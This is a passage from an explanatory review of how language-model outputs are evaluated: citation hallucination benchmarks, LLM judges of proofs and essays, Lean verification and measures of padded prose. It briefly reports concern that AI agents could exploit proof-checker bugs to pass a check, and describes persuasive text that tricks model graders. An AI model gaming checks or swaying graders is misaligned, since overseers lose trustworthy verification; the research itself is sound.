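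The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question is whether a court would admit testimony that a defendant had planned to be 1,000 miles away on the day of the crime. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of these papers have more than 1,000 citations, and half have between 5 and 30. Another language model writes a natural follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so each conversation has three answers.

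To limit costs, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of the first three subjects and sampled up to five claims per answer. That gives at most 1,500 claims per subject for each model. The judge then works through these steps:

1. A language model extracts claims that have both a citation and some content attributed to the cited work.
2. It searches for each cited work, in up to five rounds, and opens web pages and PDFs where snippets are not enough.
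3. It selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. GPT-5-mini decides whether the reference exists as described, and whether it supports everything the claim attributes to it. If the passages don't settle the matter, a model with its own web search takes over.

A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check, because its reference is faulty or it contains a faithfulness error. Some of these claims may still be true. The count excludes uncited claims and expressions of uncertainty.

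Programming answers rarely have citations, so the judge checks for software packages, functions and settings that don't exist. If it finds one, it flags the whole answer. HalluHard's overall average therefore combines three per-claim rates with one per-answer rate.

| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search |
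|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming (per answer) | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The best setup, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had an average rate of about 30%, half its rate without search. Excluding programming, search reduced its rate per claim from 71% to 31%. But with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases, and Claude did slightly worse on programming.

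These models date from late 2025, when hallucination rates were already falling quickly. Without reasoning or search, GPT-5 averaged 72%, and GPT-5.2, released four months later, averaged 59%. Newer models have probably improved further, so HalluHard's comparisons between conditions are likely to stay accurate longer than its rates.

In the three subjects with citations, models made more errors in later answers. A model receives the whole conversation with each new question, including its own mistakes, and Fan and colleagues often found it repeating a wrong citation. In the research conversations, 4% to 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared later. Programming errors became less frequent, perhaps because the follow-up questions narrowed the task from building a whole program to fixing one function.

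More reasoning did not consistently reduce errors. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46% without reasoning, 29% at low effort, 34% at medium and 26% at high. Claude's was about 45% at every setting. At higher effort, both models cited more works and made more claims, which gave them more opportunities for error.

A smaller experiment with 350 short questions compared obscure subjects with invented ones. Models abstained more often when asked about artworks and papers that did not exist than when asked about real artworks by little-known artists or real papers with few citations. This fits the experiments on familiar names, since a real but obscure title may appear in the training text just often enough to encourage a guess.

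### Real references that do not support the claim

Fan and colleagues give an example of the harder kind of citation error. A model wrote that the SimpleQA benchmark covers "diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge", and cited the paper that introduced it. But that paper says "reference answers should not change over time". Looking up the title would not have revealed the error, because the paper exists and the citation details are correct.

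The published rates for the research questions are enough to separate the two faults. A claim fails if either check fails, so subtracting the claims with faulty references from all failed claims leaves those whose reference is sound but does not support them.

| Share of all claims | Faulty reference | Sound reference, unsupported content | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
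| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |

Search removed more than three quarters of the faulty references for both models, but it was much less effective against unsupported content. Among claims with a sound reference, the unsupported share fell from 74% to 24% for Claude, but only from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2.

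This is likely because a search result usually shows a paper's title and authors but not its details. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, so Claude may have done better partly because it chose sources it could read, though a reader might still prefer the research papers.

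Some of the faulty references are to real works. The judge is told to accept a citation only if every detail matches, and it rejected one genuine article because the model gave its pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645. The figures in the first column are therefore upper limits on the share of invented works. Similarly, a claim fails the content check if the source supports only part of it, so the second column counts small exaggerations as well as inventions.

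### How well the judge agrees with people

To test the judge, two postgraduate students independently extracted and checked the claims in ten answers to research questions. This took around ten hours, because they had to understand the papers first. They found about 120 claims in common. The judge found all of these and a few valid claims that one or both students had overlooked.

| Agreement on | Reference | Content |
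|---|---:|---:|
| Between the two students | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge and the students' consensus | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search and the consensus | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE and the consensus | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's judge agreed with the students about content more often than SAFE did, but only by about seven claims, all from ten answers in one subject. Reading full sources explains only part of this difference. In about half of the cases where HalluHard's judge was right about content and SAFE was wrong, SAFE lacked the necessary passage. In the rest, the two programs differed in how strictly they compared wording.

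The students also disagreed about how closely a source must match a claim. One wanted the claim's own terms to appear in the source, while the other accepted a clear paraphrase. A similar question arose when an answer cited a psychologist's book for the advice to support struggling students by asking them questions, and added sample questions for a physics class. The judge rejected the claim because the book does not contain those questions. The OpenAI model and both students accepted them as illustrations of the book's advice.

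In a second check, one person reviewed the judge's decisions on 100 legal claims and agreed with 94% of those on references and 86% of those on content. Seeing the decisions first may have made the person more likely to agree.

The judge's error rate of about 12% is large relative to the measured rate of 30%. If all the judge's errors ran in the same direction, Claude's true rate on research questions with search could be as low as about 18% or as high as about 42%. The judge was sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient, so the real distortion is probably smaller. It should also affect competing models in similar ways, so large differences between them are more trustworthy than the exact rates.

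### Why scores from different tests are not comparable

On LongFact, the questions Wei and colleagues wrote to go with SAFE, OpenAI's GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of about 1% without web search. On HalluHard, GPT-5 with reasoning and no search had a rate of 65%. LongFact covers subjects that are well documented on the web, while HalluHard tests obscure details and checks them against the model's own citations. AA-Omniscience uses another denominator, the number of responses that are not fully correct.

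A detector's score can also depend on how errors are annotated and measured. Belikova and Rykov scored a single prediction against annotations of characters, words, names and whole sentences, using the usual measure for each, and got scores ranging from 0.27 to 1.00.

For example, suppose a detector highlights "Cassini" in the specimen passage's sentence "Giovanni Cassini discovered it in 1655". Three annotators could reasonably mark the same error in three ways.

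| Annotator's marking | Exact match | Character overlap (F1) | Inside the marking? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cassini | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Giovanni Cassini | 0 | 0.61 | 1 |
| Giovanni Cassini discovered it | 0 | 0.38 | 1 |

Character overlap here is twice the number of characters that both the detector and the annotator marked, divided by the sum of their two counts. "Cassini" has 7 characters and "Giovanni Cassini" has 16, including the space, so the second score is (2 × 7)/(7 + 16) = 14/23, or 0.61.

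People do disagree in this way. Belikova and Rykov examined Mu-SHROOM, a test in which several annotators had marked the errors in each of 154 English outputs. When two annotators' markings differed, one set lay inside the other in 22% of cases. They then treated each annotator in turn as a detector and scored that person's markings against those of the others.

| Measure | Against what most of the others marked | Against everything any of them marked |
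|---|---:|---:|
| Exact match | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Character overlap (F1) | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Containment | 0.41 | 0.75 |

A careful human annotator can therefore score 0.07 or 0.75 for the same work. On this test, a detector with an exact-match score of 0.29 would be about as good as a person, even though the score sounds poor.

Belikova and Rykov devised the last measure, containment, themselves. It gives credit when a highlighted passage lies wholly inside an annotator's marking, so it doesn't penalise a detector for being more specific than the annotator. But it is easy to exploit, because highlighting a single character in each marked passage earns a perfect score while covering only 3% of the marked text. Belikova and Rykov recommend reporting it together with a measure of overlap.

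Test sets also differ in where their errors come from. Some contain mistakes that models made in ordinary use. Others contain mistakes that researchers provoked, for instance by withholding a document the model needed, or inserted into correct text. Inserted errors are easy to label and balance across types, but a detector may learn to recognise traces of the insertion, so a high score on such a test does not guarantee that it will find natural errors.

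*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested 14 language models as detectors on a new benchmark, HaluCheck, and found that models with higher scores also tended to be better at finding natural errors. The models' scores differed more when they had to locate an error. On the English part of one HaluCheck dataset, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an accuracy of 85% and GPT-5.4 had 71%, but their F1 scores for marking the faulty words were 73% and 43%. Models that made fewer errors in their own writing tended to mark the faulty words more accurately, probably because both tasks depend on knowing the facts.

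## Checking the steps of an argument

Suppose a student simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two 6s, which leaves 1/4. The answer is right, but the step is invalid. Crossing out the 2s in 12/24 also leaves 1/4, although 12/24 is 1/2. A grader who checks only the final answer to the first problem will miss the error.

This problem is worse for proofs. If the task is to prove a statement, every attempt ends with that statement, so a grader can't tell from the last line whether the proof is correct. The grader has to check whether each step follows from the earlier ones and whether any steps are missing. An invalid step is a different fault from post-hoc reasoning, in which every step can be valid.

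Knowing the right answer does little to help a model find a bad step. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) had four inexpensive models check 600 pieces of step-by-step reasoning, with and without access to the correct answer. The models identified the first bad step in 58% to 67% of cases either way. Of 12 statistical comparisons, 11 showed no significant difference, and the other showed a negligible one.

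Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had models write proofs in a simple notation that a program can check. The proofs often contained inferences that the same model rejected when given them on their own. This is one reason to check a proof separately from writing it.

### Language models as graders of proofs

Checking proofs by hand is slow, so developers often use an LLM judge. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such judges with human experts. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. The 48 experts, all with doctoral-level training in mathematics or theoretical computer science, spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements.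 Grades ran from 0 to 1, and a proof needed at least 0.9 to pass, which allows only minor gaps in the explanation.

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table converts the published rates for three judges into numbers per 100 proofs.

| Judge | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs rejected | Share of passed proofs that are flawed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74 | 12 | 6 | 17% |
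| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 13 | 8 | 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 24 | 2 | 27% |

GPT-5.2 Pro was the strongest judge, but it still passed 38% of the flawed proofs, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 75%. DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was the closest to the experts', but only because the flawed proofs it passed were partly offset by the correct proofs it failed. A judge can therefore match the average human grade while misgrading about a fifth of the proofs.

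The judges were most lenient in combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct an object with certain properties. Llama's grades there were on average 0.36 higher than the experts'. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 gave grades about 0.15 lower than the experts', probably because experts accept proofs that leave out routine steps.

Some flawed proofs relied on unstated simplifications of a hard problem. In one problem about arbitrary graphs, models assumed the graph was finite so that their argument would end. The experts often deducted 0.5 to 0.75 for faults like this, while the LLM judges often gave partial credit for a persuasive structure. The newest of these judges date from around the end of 2025. Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that judges fail on problems they can't solve, so newer models, which solve much harder problems, probably grade better.

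Partial credit is a particular problem in olympiads, where a marking scheme gives points for each part of a solution. An error in a fundamental step can invalidate later parts that depend on it, so a grader who scores each part separately will give too many points. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, produced 48 solutions by planting errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They penalised errors in fundamental steps more heavily, and two experts graded the solutions from 0 to 7.

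They measured agreement with *quadratic weighted kappa*,

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2 O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2 E_{ij}},$$

where $O_{ij}$ is how often one grader gave $i$ and the other gave $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is how often this would happen by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. A disagreement of four points counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of one.

The two experts' agreement was 0.76. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. All the models scored below 0.70 against the human grades, even with a reference solution and the marking scheme. The best model scored 0.53 without these.

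Three of the four models compared in detail gave between 1.4 and 2.2 points too many on average. This is consistent with them crediting the parts of a solution and missing the error that invalidated those parts, but the averages don't show which errors were responsible. The test is also small, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

### What prompts and repeated judging change

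One remedy is to tell the judge to be strict. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models. People had already graded the proofs, which models wrote in answer to olympiad-level problems. The researchers measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of sound proofs a judge accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects, so a judge that accepts everything scores 50%.

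Balanced accuracy, averaged across three prompts, ranged from 76.6% for the small model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models did worse mainly because they accepted more flawed proofs. The strictest prompt, which demanded a step-by-step check, made most models reject nearly every flawed proof but also many sound ones, much as lowering a detector's threshold would. With this prompt, GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points.

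Naik and colleagues found two common ways that judges missed errors. Some repeated the flawed reasoning and approved it. Others noticed a gap, filled it in themselves, and graded the proof as if it had included the missing argument. One new prompt uses this tendency to fill gaps by having the judge repair the proof, then reject the original if the repair was more than trivial.

With 12 specialised prompts, the small model GPT-OSS-120B identified the error in all but 3 of 140 flawed proofs. The strictest prompt found only 108 of the errors, so using a variety of prompts helped. But some prompts rejected up to 37% of sound proofs, so rejecting every proof that any prompt flagged would be a mistake.

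The researchers' final method instead collects 12 verdicts and accepts a proof if at least 8 are favourable. Five come from a general prompt and seven from specialised prompts, including an adversarial one. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, about level with the largest models tested. The share of proofs on which it gave the same verdict three times in a row rose from 77% to 92%. Smaller models can therefore check olympiad proofs about as well as larger ones, but they need varied prompts and a vote in addition to strict instructions.

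Grading repeatedly with one model helps less, because a vote removes random mistakes but not mistakes the model makes consistently. When Ospanov and colleagues took the most common of 16 grades from one model, agreement with the experts improved by only about 5%.

Their own method, MABGrader, is closer to a debate. The model writes a defence of each grade from 0 to 7. In a separate role, it then repeatedly picks a grade and rates how fair the defence for that grade is, concentrating on grades whose defences have been rated highly or that it has rarely rated. MABGrader raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts to 0.63, from 0.45 with a majority vote using one standard prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved only from 0.64 to 0.66. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it would not work on a new theorem.

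Splitting the checking among several judges can also help. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) found that one general judge agreed poorly with people on 80 solutions. A set of five judges, one for the final answer and four for different kinds of faulty step, reached an F1 score of 0.93. The researchers chose the judges partly by their results on the same 80 solutions, so this score may be too high.

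Model judges do not always follow marking instructions. Gonzalez and colleagues told GPT-5.2 Pro to penalise proofs that used advanced theorems without deriving them. The correlation between its grades and the experts' barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67. The experts had graded more permissively, so if the model had fully followed the instruction, its grades should have differed more from theirs.

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates solutions to research problems with no known answer by showing each solution to a model and measuring how well the model then solves related problems with known answers. A sound method should help more than a faulty one. With GPT-OSS-120B, this test separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.71 when the same model judged the solutions directly.

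### Judges swayed by weak justifications

LLM judges can give credit for a phrase that only sounds like a reason. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, had 17 models choose between two answers, then added text supporting the wrong one. One addition was "Most experts agree B is correct, as it is commonly cited." Brief appeals like this to authority and common knowledge misled the models more than longer invented arguments did.

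Even putting words such as "let me think" between the two answers lowered accuracy, by 10% to 15% in the worst cases. The wrong answer always came second in that test, so the words may simply have made the models favour the answer that followed them.

The models were easiest to sway on questions about which answer people would prefer, where there is no fact to look up. Reasoning models did worse than ordinary ones on these questions. Prompting models to value logic or reconsider their answers raised accuracy by up to 10% on factual questions but had little effect on preference questions. Asking reasoning models to reflect sometimes lowered their accuracy on preference questions by 8%.

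*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language to wrong solutions from six sets of mathematics problems, and all 14 language model judges tended to raise their scores. Even GPT-4o, the most resistant, gave scores up to 4.2% higher.

Removing obvious rhetoric would not solve the problem. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 41 ways of writing a misleading explanation for judges that can also read images. The amount of flattery, urgency or appeal to authority in an explanation had almost no correlation with how well it misled them.

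*C2-Faith* (2026) examined o4-mini's explanations of its verdicts on altered reasoning steps. When o4-mini wrongly accepted a step, its explanation tended to include phrases such as "directly follows". It caught errors better in steps that contained fractions, roots or sums than in steps made up mostly of procedural words such as "substitute" and "cancel". An argument written entirely in prose may therefore be harder for a judge to check than an equation.

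### Proof assistants

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a small component called the *kernel* accepts a proof only if it follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems, regardless of how persuasive the wording is. The student's simplification of 16/64 would fail because no theorem allows crossing out matching digits.

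An author can still leave a gap in a Lean proof with the placeholder "sorry", or add a false axiom. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* recommends a command that exposes both by listing everything the proof assumes.

It is harder to tell whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Nobody could prove this version, so someone would eventually notice the mistake. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it.

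Formal proofs can also cover less than a reader assumes. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary.

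The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, shows what a thorough check involves. Levent Alpöge released the AI-written proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day after four checks:

1. The hypothesis was already stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the wording.
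2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the main theorems assume nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

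The community used several checkers because any one of them may have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being told to. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

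The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case, because experts had already checked its formal statement. The classification of finite simple groups, another large theorem with a recent Lean proof, has a formal statement that depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena post, its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this danger *specification risk* and leave it to people to manage.

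### When the reference answer is wrong

A formal proof can be checked without an answer key, but most tests of reasoning require one, and it may contain errors. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. To avoid using an LLM judge, the researchers required nearly all answers to be numbers that would be hard to guess.

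GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with web access, but the researchers had first marked several more of its answers wrong. They consulted the physicists who had written those problems and found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. Once corrected, these solutions all agreed with Astra's. Two questions also did not fully specify their conventions, so the researchers changed the answer key to allow for the different choices the models had made.

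This problem grows as models improve. If a key is wrong on 4 of 100 questions and a model is wrong on 2 others, the key is wrong in 4 of the 6 disagreements. Rechecking only the disagreements helps, but it misses any question where the key and the model have the same wrong answer.

The physics test graded only final answers, so it did not directly check the steps. But a faulty method is much less likely to give the right answer on these problems than on 16/64. For example, one problem was set in four-dimensional spacetime, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used formulas that hold only in five dimensions and got wrong answers.

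### Essays, law and policy

Some of this also applies to arguments in ordinary prose. A reader can ask whether the conclusion follows from the stated premises and, if it doesn't, what else would have to be true for it to follow. In the specimen passage, the argument was that there is life on Titan because Titan has liquid water and life needs liquid water. Adding the premise that there is life wherever there is liquid water makes the argument valid, and writing that premise out shows how strong an assumption the argument needs.

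The main dispute is often over an argument's premises. Suppose an essay argues that a city should ban cars from its centre because this would reduce pollution. The argument assumes that the benefit of cleaner air outweighs the harm to drivers and shops. Software can point out this assumption, but checking the logic will not show whether it is right.

Unstated steps are also harder to judge outside mathematics. Experts in complex analysis largely agree on which steps are too routine to write down, but in politics one reader may reject a step that another finds obvious. A judge that supplies the missing step itself, as Naik and colleagues' judges sometimes did, may therefore implicitly favor one side.

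Software can check some parts of legal reasoning. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on an exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal and required each justification to name the relevant provision and show how the facts met its conditions. The models tended to cite provisions that were irrelevant or did not exist. Software can catch an invented provision by searching the statute, but deciding whether a real one is relevant takes legal judgment.

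What counts as the right decision may be unclear. *Judge AI* (2026) gave GPT-4o cases from earlier experiments with federal judges and law students. Like the students, the model applied the law strictly, while the judges were more willing to depart from it. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) asks whether the standard should be what judges do or what the law formally requires. GPT-4o looks worse than the judges if the standard is what judges do, and better if it is what the law formally requires.

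The same problem can arise with the meaning of a single word. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses an American judge, Kevin Newsom, who used ChatGPT to test the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". Using it this way assumes that the question has one correct answer. If ordinary speakers disagree about what the word covers, a single confident answer hides the ambiguity that the court has to resolve.

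## Measuring padded and thinly argued prose

A grader can't check an essay on whether a city should ban cars for missing steps, as they could a proof, because the essay has no answer key or agreed list of steps. Some researchers instead ask experienced readers to mark the weak passages. Others count stock phrases or premises, since many stock phrases or few premises might indicate weakness.

### What copy-editors call slop

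*Slop* is low-quality text, usually machine-written, that readers find padded, generic or uninformative. To make the word measurable, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 experts to define it. Six worked in natural language processing, five in writing, and the rest in machine learning, engineering, linguistics and philosophy. Nine mentioned irrelevance, seven factual errors, seven repetition and five low density. The researchers sorted the answers into seven faults on three axes:

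- *Information utility* covers density, meaning how much a text conveys for its length, and relevance to the task.
- *Information quality* covers factual accuracy and bias. Bias includes a missing point of view, as in a film review that gives only the film's budget and rating.
- *Style quality* covers structure, coherence and tone. Faults of structure are repetition and reliance on templates.

Three copy-editors, each with at least 15 years' experience, then annotated texts from a collection of 150 news articles and 100 short answers to search queries. People wrote some of the articles and models wrote the rest. The editors first decided whether a text was slop, then highlighted faulty passages and labelled the faults. All three annotated the same 45 articles and 10 answers so that the researchers could compare their judgments.

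They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), a simpler form of the kappa used for olympiad grades. They also used Gwet's AC1, which has the same maximum but estimates chance agreement differently, giving higher scores when a label is rare.

| Judgment | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Slop or not (range across pairs of editors) | −0.12 to 0.11 | 0.07 to 0.21 |
| Factuality | 0.18 | 0.75 |
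| Bias | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Density | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Coherence | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Relevance | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Tone | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Structure | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The editors barely agreed on which texts were slop, so the label could reflect personal taste. Readers may agree more about particular faults than about the overall verdict. Measured by AC1, agreement was higher for four of the seven faults, but kappa was low for all seven.

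AC1 and kappa can differ this much on the same data. Suppose two editors each mark 5 of 100 texts as thin, and only one text is marked by both. They agree on 92 texts, but 91 of them are texts that neither marked. AC1 is 0.91 and kappa is 0.16. Similarly, two of the editors rarely used the density label, and their AC1 on it was 0.94. The third used it far more often, and the AC1 between that editor and the other two was only 0.23 and 0.30. Much of the apparent agreement is therefore agreement that a fault is absent. The best evidence for the reply is that the first two editors reached a kappa of 0.51 on factuality, the fault that depends least on taste.

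The editors agreed more on where the problems were. Depending on the pair of editors, 64% to 80% of the passages one editor highlighted overlapped with the other's highlights. Some of this overlap must be due to chance, because one editor made about 13 highlights per article.

In news articles, the faults that predicted a verdict of slop were irrelevance, low density, bias, incoherence and poor tone. In the short answers, they were mainly factual errors and poor structure. Texts with more highlights were also more likely to be judged slop, with a correlation of 0.63. But the editors had instructions to highlight passages if they had judged a text to be slop, so the procedure may have produced part of this correlation.

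### Automatic scores for slop

Shaib and colleagues also tried to predict the editors' verdicts with software. The best predictors used only sentence structure, such as how deeply clauses were nested, and had AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.68. Standard measures of vocabulary, repetition and readability did worse.

LLM judges detected slop poorly even when given the editors' full guide. People called 34% of the texts slop, while GPT-5 called 8% slop, o3-mini 7% and DeepSeek-V3 3%. GPT-5 found only 12% of the texts that people had labelled as slop, and 38% of its flags were right, little better than the 34% expected from flagging at random. When the researchers asked it to look for one fault at a time, it flagged most of the articles in which people had highlighted something, with a precision of 81%. Flagging every article would have been just as precise, because people had highlighted something in 82%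 of them.

Newer models may be better judges. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published findings on recent models and found that 44% had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. But of the ten findings about models as judges, reviewers and raters, three had persisted or grown stronger.

Another approach is to count habits instead of predicting verdicts. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) scored 19,928 texts from 18 models on four habits: exceeding the requested length, starting repeated attempts at a task with the same five words, writing paragraphs of similar length, and overusing certain fixed constructions. Kimi K2.6 had the lowest score and Mistral Large the highest. The order of the other models depended on how the habits were weighted, and none of 500 random changes to the weights preserved the full ranking. A few texts could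 also distort a score. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the worst score for length, 19.2, because three of its replies ran to more than 2,000 words when the prompt asked for 25 to 70. Capping the effect of each reply would have reduced that score to 8.3.

Taste remains a problem even when many readers vote. Roongta and colleagues cite a study by Garbacea and colleagues in which 115 people voted on model answers. The correlation between a voter's own ranking of the models and the overall ranking averaged 0.04 by one method and 0.43 by another.

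A style typical of language models does not show that a claim is false. SlopBench's score does not measure truth or reasoning, and factual errors were not a significant predictor of slop in the copy-edited news articles. All the models in SlopBench used em dashes at least 12 times as often as the human writers in its comparison texts, but a dash does not affect whether a sentence is true. In the specimen passage, the claim that Titan's ocean is 80 kilometres deep is short, specific and free of stock phrases, but the source it cites does not exist.

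### Counting claims by hand

Simple formulas for information density count kinds of words. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) divides the number of content words, such as nouns and verbs, by the number of function words, such as "the" and "of". "Ambitious cities embrace bold solutions and build vibrant communities" has eight content words and one function word, so it scores 8. "A ban would cut the soot in the air by a fifth" scores 5/7, or about 0.7, although it gives much more information. According to the study, the ratio does not directly measure accuracy or how informative a text is.

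A reader can get a better measure by listing a text's distinct claims. The following paragraph is made up for illustration.

> In today's rapidly changing world, the question of whether cities should ban cars from their centres has become more important than ever. Cars play a significant role in modern urban life, and their impact on our communities cannot be ignored. One of the key benefits of a ban is that it would reduce air pollution, leading to cleaner air for everyone. Cleaner air is essential, because air quality has a major effect on the health of residents. At the same time, it is important to recognise that some shopkeepers may have concerns about losing customers. Ultimately, cities must strike a careful balance between the needs of all stakeholders in order to build a better future.

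Leaving out repetition, and statements that hardly anyone would dispute or that would fit almost any policy, the paragraph makes three claims:

1. Banning cars from city centres would reduce air pollution.
2. Air quality has a major effect on residents' health.
3. Some shopkeepers may worry about losing customers.

That is three claims in 115 words, or 2.6 per 100 words. All three fit in one 20-word sentence, which makes 15 claims per 100 words: "Banning cars from city centres would reduce air pollution, which affects residents' health, but some shopkeepers may fear losing customers."

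Another reader might drop the second claim as too obvious, or add a claim that the question has become more important. The count is therefore most useful when one person applies the same rule to two drafts. An argument can have a high density and still be shallow. The short version leaves out how much of the pollution comes from cars in the centre and whether drivers would move to nearby streets.

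Automatic scores for depth can miss the same gaps. *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing* (2026) uses a language model to label the parts of an essay. An essay scores 1 if it has only claims, 2 if it gives reasons, and 3 if it adds evidence or answers a counterargument. The specimen's argument for life on Titan gives a reason, so it would score at least 2 even though the conclusion does not follow from it. Citing an invented study as evidence could raise the score to 3.

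### What model help does to an argument

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini, and 27 of those used it to write a large part of their text. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among these heavy users than in the group without a model. Heavy users also relied more on statistics and expert opinion, and less on personal experience. The published test statistics imply differences of about 1.2 standard deviations for statistics and 0.7 for expert opinion. Pronouns were half as common in their essays.

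The trial randomised access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. People with weak opinions may have been more likely to let the model write for them, which would explain some of the neutral essays. GPT-4o classified the arguments by the kind of support they offered, but did not test whether the statistics were real or relevant, so the results do not measure how good that support was.

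A second experiment is better evidence that models cause such changes, because the models and the students revised the same drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave three models 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars, along with an expert's comments, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, while the students changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than about 5%.

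Even when asked to correct grammar, a model could damage an argument. One student wrote that "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons, perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku reversed the premise, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which the premise no longer supported. It also dropped "perhaps".

In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked models to improve student essays and other short arguments, then compared the versions on 57 measures. One was the depth of a tree that a program builds by linking each statement to those it explains, supports or contrasts with. The tree is deeper when, for example, a reason has its own supporting reason. The models' versions consistently had shallower trees, except in a set of very short texts. In the longer texts, the best model's versions also had, on average,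 2.5 to 8.9 fewer sentences classified as premises.

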